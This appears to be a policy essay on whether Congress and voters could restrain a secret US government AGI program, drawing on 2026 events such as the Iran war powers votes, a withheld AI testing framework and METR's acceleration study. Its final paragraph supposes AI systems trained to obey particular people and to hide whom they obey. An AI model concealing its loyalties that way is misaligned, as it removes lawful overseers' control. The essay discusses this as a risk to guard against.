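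Once Congress has authorized a secret AGI program, a simple majority cannot reliably stop it. A law to end the program needs either the president's signature or two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. If every member votes, that means 290 representatives and 67 senators, so 34 senators are enough to sustain a veto. Ordinary legislation and impeachment are both very hard to use against a president whose party stays loyal.

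| Tool | Votes needed if every member votes | Main weakness against a secret program |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing new money | 218 representatives or 51 senators | Officials may have other funds |
| Passing a law over a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | Most members may not know the facts |
| Rejecting a nominee | 51 senators | The vote comes before the official takes the job |
| Subpoena | Usually a majority of one committee | Officials can refuse and argue in court |
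| Impeachment and removal | 218 representatives and 67 senators | It requires evidence that officials control |

Control of funding is Congress's most promising tool, because a government program ends unless both chambers renew its funding. Either chamber can refuse, and the president cannot veto a refusal. In practice Congress passes spending in large bills, so members who want to stop one program may have to risk shutting down much of the government. They can instead attach a ban to a bill the president needs, as Congress did with Angola, but he can veto the whole bill.

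Confirmation gives the Senate a vote on officials only when they are first appointed. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress* (2026) records that senators confirmed Jay Clayton as Director of National Intelligence by 51 to 47 on 28 July 2026. Ten weeks later President Trump also put him in charge of the Super Intelligence Force. The Senate had not voted on the second job by 1 December, although that job may affect AI policy more than the first.

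Enforcing a subpoena can take longer than the rest of a president's term. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Donald McGahn, a former White House counsel, in April 2019, but he did not testify until June 2021, after President Trump had left office. Congress can hold an official in contempt, but it normally relies on the Justice Department, which the president controls, to prosecute. Congress can remove a president only through impeachment, and the Senate has never convicted one.

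### When companies have already paid

The War Department needed money from Congress in 1944 because nobody else was paying for plutonium plants. A secret AGI program could start with data centers that companies have already built and models they have already trained. Suppose a company has spent $50 billion on a system, and officials want to run copies of it secretly for $100 million a year. Congress can refuse only the $100 million, and officials might find that money without asking for more, because Congress usually lets the Pentagon move several billion dollars a year between accounts.

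Presidents have used such flexibility against the wishes of Congress. In 2019 Congress provided $1.375 billion for barriers on the Mexican border, far less than President Trump wanted. He declared an emergency and made about $6 billion of Pentagon money available for them. Both chambers voted to end the emergency, but he vetoed their resolution and the House failed to override him.

A company might even provide access for free. Federal law helps protect Congress's control of spending by restricting the government's use of unpaid services and generally requiring officials to deposit the money they receive in the Treasury. But a company can agree in writing to work without payment, and the Pentagon has legal authority to accept some gifts. In October 2025 it accepted $130 million from an anonymous donor to help pay troops during a government shutdown. After Iran-Contra, Congress required covert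 action findings to state whether an outside party would help fund an operation or take a significant part in it. The requirement does not cover government contractors, and an AI company working on a secret program would probably be one.

Private ownership also gives Congress some advantages. Company executives cannot claim the president's privilege to keep advice confidential, so a committee can question them under oath. Congress can regulate the company directly and forbid officials to spend their paid time on a particular use of AI, even if the computing is free. These options still depend on somebody telling Congress about the arrangement. A government-owned facility would be easier to control through the budget, because Congress would pay for its electricity, repairs and replacement chips and could attach conditions each year.

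When Congress cuts off a program's money, the work can also move to a more secret part of the budget. In 2003 Congress ended funding for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon research program that aimed to detect terrorists by searching huge collections of data. The program was public, and both parties opposed it because of fears about privacy. But the law let some of the tools continue for foreign intelligence under a classified annex, and reporters later found that parts of the research had moved to the NSA.

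### Investigations that voters can watch

Congress can hurt a president politically even when it cannot pass a law. Douglas Kriner and Eric Schickler studied investigations from 1953 to 2006 and estimated in *Investigating the President* (2014) that 20 additional days of investigative hearings in a month lowered a president's approval rating by about 2.5 percentage points. In a survey experiment, they also found that congressional investigations reduced support for a president. A 2.5-point loss can matter to a president who needs votes in Congress or faces a close election.

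Kriner and Schickler's explanation depends on publicity. Hearings give reporters new material and give a few critics' accusation the authority of a congressional committee. A closed hearing about an AGI program would do neither unless someone described it in public. Members could still complain vaguely, as Senator Wyden did about telephone surveillance in 2011, but voters would have little reason to believe them over the president.

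Closed hearings let witnesses discuss secrets and give members less reason to perform for the cameras. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did much of its best work in private, but it could press its views through nuclear legislation and the Atomic Energy Commission's budget. A committee without that leverage needs public attention to put pressure on the executive.

The largest political damage may also come before any hearing begins. In a New York Times/CBS News poll, Reagan's approval fell from 67% to 46% within a month of the Iran-Contra disclosures, and the joint public hearings did not open until the following May. The hearings revealed much more about what officials had done, but the news itself had already caused the sudden loss of support. An investigation that stayed classified throughout would neither inform the public nor cause such a loss of support.

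### The Iran war of 2026

Congress spent much of 2026 trying to restrain President Trump over a war with Iran that could not be hidden. The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. Trump had no authorization from Congress, and members forced repeated votes under the War Powers Resolution of 1973. That law requires presidents to withdraw forces from hostilities after 60 days, with a possible 30-day extension, unless Congress approves. As the deadline approached, the administration argued that a ceasefire on 7 April had stopped the 60-day count. It notified Congress of new military action in July, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to advance latest attempt to limit Trump's Iran war powers*.

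Members used joint resolutions, which become law if the president signs them or Congress overrides his veto, and concurrent resolutions, which do not go to the president. The 1973 law lets Congress order a withdrawal by concurrent resolution, but Anderson (2026), in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, explains that most lawyers think *Chadha* made that provision unconstitutional. Republican leaders controlled both chambers, but special rules let opponents force votes on concurrent resolutions in the House and on either kind in the Senate.

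| Date in 2026 | Chamber | Type of measure | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Senate | Joint | 47 | 53 |
| 5 March | House | Concurrent | 212 | 219 |
| 16 April | House | Concurrent | 213 | 214 |
| 19 May | Senate | Joint | 50 | 47 |
| 3 June | House | Concurrent | 215 | 208 |
| 23 June | Senate | Concurrent | 50 | 48 |
| 24 June | Senate | Joint | 47 | 50 |
| 23 July | House | Concurrent | 214 | 208 |
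| 23 July | Senate | Joint | 47 | 49 |
| 30 July | Senate | Joint | 49 | 50 |
| 15 September | House | Concurrent | 220 | 204 |
| 24 September | Senate | Concurrent | 49 | 50 |
| 19 November | Senate | Concurrent | 48 | 51 |

The Senate votes on joint resolutions were procedural, so the successful vote on 19 May only brought a measure out of committee. The House and Senate both approved the same measure only once. Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 559* (2026) records the House vote on 3 June, and the U.S. Senate's *06 23 2026 Senate Floor* (2026) records the Senate's agreement on 23 June, 115 days into the war. Zengerle (2026) reported in *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war* that this was the first time since 1973 that both chambers had told a president to withdraw forces.

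The White House told reporters that the resolution had "no significance", according to ABC News' *Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump* (2026). It argued that Congress could not bind the president with a measure he had no chance to veto. The next day, opponents of the war tried to advance a joint resolution that could have become law. By then Trump had held a tense meeting with Republican senators, and some changed their votes. The attempt failed 47 to 50, according to Voteview's *119th Congress > Senate > Vote 851* (2026).

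Even the June majorities were 16 votes short in the Senate and 67 short in the House of the two-thirds needed to override a veto, assuming the same number of members voted. The larger Democratic majorities that take office in January, with 56 senators and a projected 258 representatives, will also fall short of two-thirds.

Anderson thinks such resolutions can still have legal effects. Presidents defend their power to use force partly by pointing to long practice that Congress has accepted, and a formal vote of opposition weakens that claim. Such a vote may also make courts more willing to hear a case. He cites the war in Yemen during Trump's first term, when members failed to override a veto but later put some limits into defense bills that Trump needed to sign. Neither a court nor a president could infer that Congress had accepted or opposed a program most members had never heard of.

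Members were slower to use their control of money. On 8 August the Senate passed a stopgap spending bill by 90 votes to 6, nine days after 49 senators had voted to advance a measure ending the war. Republicans were trying to provide up to $73 billion in new war funding, but the money stalled in the Senate because they had combined it with a voting bill, according to CBS News' *House votes to limit Trump's power to strike Iran for 3rd time*. The war went on without that money and had cost $48.3 billion by 13 November.

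Voters had a chance to judge the war in the midterm elections, and Republicans lost both chambers. Yet the outgoing Senate rejected the next resolution sixteen days later, with one fewer vote in favor than in September. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican who had supported the September measure, opposed this one and said he would act through funding decisions instead. Josh Hawley, another Republican, said he might support cutting off money for offensive operations. Hindustan Times' *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations* (2026) reports that Democrats want to attach such a limit to the spending bill due by 11 December. Senator Peter Welch of Vermont warned that the president could move money within the Pentagon and that opponents might eventually have to sue.

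Trump did not obey the resolutions, but political pressure over the war may have restrained him. Israel National News' *Senate rejects bid to restrict Trump's Iran strikes* reported in November that he had considered new strikes since the election but had largely held back from another major offensive. Voters had seen fuel prices rise sharply and American soldiers die, and his vice president partly blamed the war for the party's defeat. A president who secretly used AGI to cripple a foreign laboratory or spy on his opponents might face none of that pressure.

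## Did Congress or voters get to see the federal AI testing framework of 2026?

While Congress was voting on a war that nobody could hide, White House officials were writing rules for testing new AI models, which they did not publish. The rules cover models built by companies, so this case only partly shows how elections and Congress would handle a secret government AGI program, but some of the difficulties are the same. Senators and a nonprofit spent months asking about a seven-page document, and officials were still refusing to release it when a national election took place.

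### What the order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three departments 60 days to set up secret tests of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to their models.

The tests and the threshold for counting as a "covered frontier model" are classified. The director of the NSA, the agency that ran the warrantless surveillance after 2001, decides which models are covered after consulting other officials. A company can ask whether a model it is developing would qualify. If it would, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The company and the government together choose these partners, which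 get early access to help protect critical infrastructure. The order rules out requiring a license to release models.

The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it does not mention Congress. The NSA must still keep the intelligence committees informed of its intelligence activities, though officials could argue that testing a company's product is not an intelligence activity.

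Companies may have felt less free to refuse than the word "voluntary" suggests. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department sent the AI company Anthropic a directive that led it to suspend worldwide access to two of its most advanced models within ninety minutes. The department used an export-control power that nobody had applied to an AI model before, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a nonprofit's lawsuit over the framework. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) suspects that the laboratories cooperated because resisting would have been worse for them.

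The review gives officials a small amount of the power that worries critics of a government AGI project. For up to 30 days, they can use a model that legislators, courts and the company's customers do not have. They might only test it, or they might try it on a foreign network. To tell which, an outsider would need to know who can use the model, what they can use it for and whether anyone keeps a record. The framework was supposed to settle some of these questions, so withholding it hides rules that limit officials as well as rules for companies.

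### A framework that companies saw

Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. When a reporter asked to see it, a White House official replied that its being unclassified didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already commented on a draft. Forlini (2026) reported in *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that on 4 August officials went through the framework with companies including Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft.

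Some of the contents leaked almost immediately. People briefed on the meetings told reporters that the framework covers only closed models, which are not released for others to download and run, and that it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" capabilities or a national security risk. During a review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access in detail. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* adds that officials from several offices would take part in the review.

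Because of the leak, voters learned something about the safeguards within days, but they waited more than four years to learn about the NSA's surveillance. Many people from competing companies knew about the framework, and several were willing to talk. A centralized AGI project would remove most of those sources, as Hadshar and Davidson feared. Congress would most need to know whether anyone outside the project can read the required logs, because the logs do little good otherwise. The published accounts did not mention any such person.

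### The security case for withholding it

Some parts of the process need to be secret. If the government published its tests, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold, and hackers could learn which skills officials consider most dangerous. Foreign spies could use a list of trusted partners to work out where to look for a model that nobody else has yet.

In a letter on 30 October, the government gave its reasons for withholding the records. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small website's summary of the letter, quotes its claim that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security." Officials also said they had drawn up the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists that companies gave them for national security purposes.

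These reasons justify withholding the tests and the list better than they justify withholding the framework. The government relied partly on an exemption for properly classified information, although the White House official had implied in August that the framework was unclassified. He may have spoken imprecisely, or officials may have classified it later, which the rules sometimes allow. By then they had discussed it with many companies. If the Harrises are right that Chinese intelligence has penetrated every leading American laboratory, China may have obtained the framework even though American voters could not see it.

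De Mooy accepts that the government should classify some technical details but thinks it could publish more about how the process works. She points out that export-control rules have for decades given public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods secret. Similar rules for AI would let companies predict which models the government would review. She concedes that a simple threshold, such as the amount of computing used in training, would miss some dangerous models and that developers could design around it.

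None of these security arguments justifies withholding the framework from Congress. Congressional committees handle far more sensitive secrets, and officials could have sent them a classified copy.

### Requests and answers

Members of Congress, a nonprofit and reporters tried to find out more about the framework or how the government was using and testing AI.

| Date in 2026 | Who asked | What they wanted | Answer known by December |
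|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August | Five Democratic senators | The policy on restricting access to advanced models | None known |
| 7 August, then a lawsuit on 1 September | Protect Democracy | The framework, its participants and its legal basis | On 30 October, officials withheld every record |
| 14 September | Senator Chuck Schumer | A classified briefing for all senators | No briefing known |
| 6 October (reported) | Two Democratic senators | Details of industry influence on the framework | None known |
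| Late October | Two senior House Democrats | A closed briefing on AI in presidential and military decisions | No briefing known |
| November | Associated Press | Information about the federal testing center | A general statement that left specific questions unanswered |

Officials may have replied privately to some of the legislators, and a classified briefing could have happened without the public knowing. But the framework stayed hidden from the public throughout August, September and October.

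Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly sent the August letter. They asked for a reply within 30 days and allowed officials to put secrets in a classified annex. Their main worry was commercial. According to MeriTalk, they warned that customers might switch to Chinese models if a "black-box" process could suddenly cut off American ones. They also urged the administration to work with Congress on a public framework set out in law.

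Warner was the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee and Schumer led the Senate Democrats, so both belonged to the Gang of Eight, the few legislators who hear about the most sensitive covert actions. They may have received private briefings about the tests and still thought other senators needed to know more. If they received none, even members of this group had to ask in public about a process that gives the NSA a leading role.

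Schumer wanted the briefing to cover the tests, Chinese access to advanced chips, and AI-enabled cyberattacks. On the day he asked for it, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president. The House had four working days left before its members went home to campaign. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* reported that Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, opposed any emergency attempt to regulate AI because he thought it would let China win the race.

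Both parties were divided. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session on AI. Among Democrats, Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligent AI, while others wanted stricter safety reviews or mandatory reporting of catastrophic risks. A bipartisan House bill would have required developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems. None of these proposals was close to becoming law.

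By 6 October, two Democratic senators wanted to know how far the industry had shaped rules that the public still could not read (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The question was reasonable because the companies had commented on a draft. Regulators often consult the companies they regulate, but they normally publish the resulting rules, so others can judge whether the companies got what they wanted.

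### Sixty pages in court

Protect Democracy sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal agencies' records and sue if an agency refuses. It said it wanted only unclassified material, such as the framework's text and the participants' identities, and not the classified tests or thresholds. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains one reason for the suit. The administration had previously retaliated against AI companies over limits they set on the use of their technology, so secret rules could allow it to favor some companies. This concern is a reason to check the rules, but it does not show that officials had misused them.

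Protect Democracy (2026) asked the judge to order the agencies to hand over the records by 30 September. The nonprofit narrowed its request after the two sides reached an agreement that month. On Friday 30 October, four days before the midterm elections, officials replied that they had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported that the refusal came despite the September agreement.

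According to Bot Mutiny's account of the government's index, most of the records were messages to AI laboratories identifying trusted partners. One record was the framework, dated 31 July. The only record officials listed about their legal authority was a draft executive order from May. They withheld it on grounds that include the confidentiality of presidential communications and legal advice, which left the public without the government's own explanation of what law allowed the framework.

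A judge can read withheld records in private and order agencies to release them, but courts usually give officials a lot of leeway on national security. No ruling on the withheld records was known by early November. A later court victory would still help the public, though Protect Democracy argued that information about the process goes out of date within weeks because companies release new models so often.

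### A question about the president's own use of AI

The House letter of late October is the most relevant to a secret AGI program, because it concerned what the president and the armed forces did with AI. Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the Judiciary and Oversight Committees, asked for a briefing by 11 November. They cited reports that Trump had spent hours in December 2025 talking to Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, and had asked it how Venezuelans would respond if American forces captured their president. They also asked about AI's possible role in a strike on an Iranian elementary school that killed 123 children.

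The two House members asked which records the White House keeps of questions to AI systems and their answers, what it has agreed with vendors and how it controls access to the data, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *Trump's AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo*. They did not ask for the president's conversations with Grok. These are sensible first questions, because a later investigation may find nothing if nobody saves what a president types into an AI system.

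Raskin and Garcia argue that the law already requires the White House to preserve these exchanges as presidential records. But the public generally cannot request a president's records until five years after he leaves office. If Trump serves his full term, that would be January 2034, after two more presidential elections. Congress can ask sooner, but a president can claim that his communications are privileged.

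Democrats sent all the congressional requests in the table while Republicans controlled both chambers. Without a majority, Democrats could not issue subpoenas or call official hearings, so the administration could ignore the requests with little consequence. This is weak evidence of what a determined majority could find out, but it suggests that an administration could also ignore the minority party's requests if a secret AGI program began while one party held both Congress and the presidency.

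Congress also had some leverage in 2026 that did not depend on subpoenas. The June order created GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which companies share information about software vulnerabilities with the government. It relies on a law that protects companies from liability for this sharing, and that protection was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official said at the launch that GOLD EAGLE would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the protection.

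Senators could have demanded the program's terms in return for renewing the law. On 8 August, five days after the senators' letter, the Senate included an extension of the law to 11 December in its stopgap spending bill. Refusing to renew it might have exposed companies and hospitals to more cyberattacks, so senators had good reason not to risk letting it lapse. It is hard for legislators to use this kind of leverage when a secret program also does something useful.

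### The testing center stops publishing

A senator can learn something from a published test result even if she cannot see the testers' methods. A Commerce Department unit now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) tests models before companies release them, and it used to publish such results. In June, officials including the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, told it to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out the executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. It kept testing models for the government.

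CAISI was already weak. In April the White House forced out a new director within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The agency's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In August Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped.

The White House then moved to supervise CAISSI more directly. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reported on 12 October that three senior CAISSI officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A White House official attributed the change to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told reporters that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. They spoke anonymously to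 protect current staff.

Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think CAISSI might gain influence, and perhaps money, by working closer to the president. Nobody has shown that an official changed a finding, but because CAISSI no longer publishes its assessments, outsiders would struggle to tell if one had. Congress has some power over the two White House offices because the Senate confirms their directors, but an informal arrangement makes it harder for a committee to work out who gave an instruction and whom to question.

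Neither the companies nor the administration has to publish the results of a review or even reveal that one took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered in September that his company had submitted its Astra model and found the process productive, but another executive might prefer to keep quiet.

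### What voters decided on 3 November

Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. Cyprus Mail's *North Carolina win gives Democrats biggest US House majority since early 1990s* (2026) put them at 258 of the 435 House seats by late November, with four races still open. It attributed the result to frustration with the economy and the Iran war, which had raised gas prices. Democrats will hold 56 of the 100 Senate seats.

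Exit polls support the economic part of that explanation. CBS News' *Democrats reach historic House majority not seen since 1992* reports that, for the second election running, most voters said inflation had caused them hardship, and more of them said their finances had worsened over the past two years. Voters who thought the economy was bad favored Democrats. The article's account of the exit polls gives no figures on AI or government secrecy. Its closest reference to presidential power is that voters were concerned about corruption, as well as prices and the war.

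In a CBS News poll reported in September, nearly two-thirds of Americans thought government policy would probably not ensure that people use AI appropriately, and a majority expected AI to take away jobs. But a voter can distrust the government's AI policy and still choose a candidate because of gas prices. Fear of losing work to AI may also have added to the economic discontent, so AI could have mattered more than the exit polls suggest.

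Voters could not judge the framework itself because they had not read it, but they could have punished the secrecy, which had been in the news since August. There is no good evidence that many did, and Myrick's experiments suggest that people care more about whether a policy works than about whether the government hid it. A future president could reasonably conclude from the November election that a costly war loses elections, but would have much less reason to expect to lose one over secret rules.

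The election may nonetheless make the framework easier to obtain. Voters angry about prices have given subpoena power to the party that spent the autumn asking for the framework. This supports the argument for a government AGI project, because it shows how an election can expose a secret that most voters never thought about. Such exposure depends on the governing party losing for some other reason and on the winners wanting to reveal the secret. When Labour took power from the Conservatives in 1974, it kept Chevaline hidden.

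### What the new majority can do

When the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, Democrats will choose the committee chairs, schedule hearings and decide what reaches the floor. If Raskin and Garcia become chairs as expected, they will be able to demand what they could only request in October. Democrats have promised many investigations, including one into how Trump and his family became richer while he was in office. They will have to divide their time between AI, these investigations and a 100-day program focused on the cost of living. Hakeem Jeffries, who is in line to become Speaker, said in September that AI would be a priority.

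A committee might get quicker results from the AI companies, which cannot claim the president's privilege, than from the White House. The White House resisted the subpoena to Donald McGahn for about 26 months, and a fight of that length beginning in January 2027 would outlast Trump's presidency. According to the government's index, officials sent the companies messages that identified the trusted partners, so the companies should have copies. Officials might still try to stop a company from complying with a subpoena on security grounds.

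The Gang of Eight has four members from each party, so the Democrats' larger numbers will not give them more seats in it. If a president limited a covert action finding to the eight, most members of the new majority would know no more about it than they would have in the minority.

Passing a law will be harder than holding a hearing. Most bills need 60 senators to end debate, so Senate Democrats will need at least four Republicans unless they change the rules. If every member votes, Democrats will need 11 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives to override a veto, or 28 representatives if Democrats win all four open House races. A bill requiring officials to show the framework to Congress might attract that much support, since some Republicans were also alarmed about AI, but a bill that took the reviews away from the president would probably struggle to get it.

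Control of funding gives Congress little leverage over this framework, because companies lend their models for review and CAISI costs only $10 million a year. Cutting that budget would mostly hurt the people whose independence Congress wants to protect. Congress could instead withhold funds from the White House offices that run the process until they hand over the seven-page framework, but that would risk a veto and perhaps a government shutdown.

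## What could be decided between two elections?

The White House kept its AI testing framework from voters for three months before the midterm elections, but the new majority can still demand it in January. As far as anyone knows, officials did nothing under the framework in those months that a later Congress could not undo. But officials with a secret AGI program might do something in three months that no later government could reverse. Whether elections could restrain them would depend on how quickly their secrets came out and when the decisive months fell relative to elections.

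### Forecasts and election dates

Situational Awareness predicts that a government project will start between late 2026 and 2028, an intelligence explosion will be under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence will exist by 2030. Americans will elect a president on 7 November 2028, and the winner will take office on 20 January 2029. The following midterm elections are on 5 November 2030, and the following presidential election is on 2 November 2032.

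If Aschenbrenner is right, voters may have one chance to choose who runs the project before the intelligence explosion begins. This helps the advocates' case a little, because voters in 2028 could look for a president they trusted with it. But they might not be able to judge what that president did until it was too late to matter.

| Start of the explosion | Months to the next regular federal election | Months to the next presidential election |
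|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | 10 | 10 |
| 20 January 2029 | 21 | 45 |
| 1 July 2029 | 16 | 40 |

An intelligence explosion that started just after the inauguration could therefore run for about 21 months before any regular federal election and about 45 before a presidential one. On Aschenbrenner's timeline, superintelligence could arrive before the midterms. Special elections might fill a few empty seats in Congress but would not replace the president.

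Some people expect the critical period to come sooner. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates from Anthropic's internal data that AI will lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by year's end. OpenAI aims to build an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An intelligence explosion early in 2028 would come only months before an election, but President Trump could not run in it.

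Others doubt that there will be an intelligence explosion at all. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September 2026, the futurist Naam argued that AI's contribution to its own improvement would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger before the process could sustain itself. He still expects very fast progress compared with other technologies, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, takes no side but thinks the AI of 2040 will look "godlike" either way. If AI took until the end of 2040 to reach that level, Americans would vote in seven regular federal elections before then, four of them presidential.

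If AGI arrives later, that helps voters only if progress is also gradual. An intelligence explosion that began in January 2037, just after an inauguration, could still run for about 21 months before the midterms. Naam's argument about speed therefore matters more here than any forecast of when AGI will be built.

### How the chance of disclosure grows with time

A leader has more reason to fear an election if a secret has longer to come out before people vote. A simple formula for the chance d that voters learn of a secret act in time is

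d = 1 − exp(−t/τ)

Here t is the number of months until the vote and τ is the average disclosure lag. The formula assumes that an act that is still secret has the same chance of coming out each month. That chance is about 2% if τ is 50 months, the lag for the NSA's warrantless surveillance. The chance that voters know about the act is then about 0.11 after 6 months, 0.21 after 12 and 0.38 after 24. It takes about 14 months to reach 0.25, the break-even point in the earlier example of a leader who considers spying on a rival.

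| Average lag τ | d at 6 months | d at 12 months | d at 24 months | Months until d reaches 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 months, as for the Iran arms sales | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 4 |
| 50 months, as for warrantless surveillance | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 14 |
| 75 months, as for Chevaline | 0.08 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 22 |

We cannot determine τ from one case. Even if the formula were exactly right, a single lag of 50 months would be compatible, at the 95% level, with an average anywhere from 14 months to more than 160 years. The average for an AGI program could also be quite different from that for past programs, because fewer people might know how officials used it.

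Real leaks also don't arrive at a constant rate. The chance that voters would hear about the surveillance program rose sharply when reporters learned of it and fell when their editor held the story. An AGI program might stay hidden for years while a handful of officials used it, then become obvious within days if one of its cyberattacks shut down a foreign power grid.

With τ at 50 months, the leader in the example would be undeterred during the last 14 months before an election. For a president elected in 2028 who wanted a second term, that period would begin in late August 2031. If voters would believe a leak only half the time, the election would have to be almost 35 months away to deter him, which would be the case only during about the first 11 months of his term.

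An election in 2032 might therefore deter a president from starting an abuse in early 2029, since the secret would have a 60% chance of coming out before the vote. But if the president went ahead anyway and could finish in six months, the public would have only an 11% chance of learning in time to stop him, whenever he started. The 11% figure matters more for an act that nobody can undo.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

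The best evidence on how quickly events might move comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied internal data from Anthropic and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which METR published on 5 November, concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

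Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. It concluded with confidence that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's uncertain estimate that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

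METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other laboratories' models are included (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so messier work may not have sped up as much. In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's best internal model said it made them around 12 times as productive on average (The Indian Express). If the company's models are improving only twice as fast, either the employees overestimate the help or other parts of the work are slowing progress.

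People still do much of the important research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them. Anthropic staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw some signs that AI working alone would soon contribute more.

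If AI progress doubled in speed, the 21 months between an inauguration and the midterms would bring about three and a half years of progress at the old rate. Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to make "a decade's leaps in a year", which would bring more than 17 years of progress in those 21 months. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites an estimate, based on interviews with AI researchers, of a possible speedup of 2 to 20 times. The 2026 evidence supports only the bottom of that range so far. But METR found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within a year, although it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times and warned that it might be missing some.

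METR's work also shows how late outsiders can be in learning about progress. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The public learned this nearly four months later, two days after the midterm elections.

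Anthropic had invited METR in but still removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup could help others go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he also acknowledged that policymakers find it hard to tell how quickly AI is improving, because most research happens inside the laboratories. Officials running a secret program would have the same reason to withhold details, and they could stop anyone like METR from publishing at all.

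### What the next government could not undo

Voters can correct many bad decisions by electing someone else. A new president could cancel a wasteful chip order, dismiss the program's managers or stop the program from spying on Americans. Some damage would remain, because officials who had read a rival's messages would still know what was in them.

A new president could do much less to correct other acts. If officials released a powerful system's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone could copy them and no government could recall every copy. A cyberattack on a Chinese laboratory might start a war. A later president could apologize or negotiate a ceasefire, but could not reverse the deaths the war had already caused.

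Control over the most advanced systems could be even harder to recover. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which its author describes as work in progress, considers how the first project to build AGI might gain a decisive strategic advantage after a large enough intelligence explosion. This means a big enough lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely. For example, the project might quickly raise its own army, disarm other countries without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building superintelligence. It would then share its power only if it chose to.

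Forethought calls these examples speculative. The outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts and how much the project relies on outside suppliers. Competitors might catch up quickly, or foreign governments might threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips until they also got access. Forethought concludes that nobody can yet rule out an explosion that is very fast, sustained and concentrated.

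Someone first has to decide whom the systems will obey. In Forethought's account, a project's governing board would by default have the final say over how its AGI behaves and over the later systems that it builds. An election changes who commands the systems if they obey whoever lawfully holds an office. But if officials train them to obey particular people, the winner of an election may take office without gaining control of the systems. The winner might not know this if those people had also told the systems to hide whom they obeyed.

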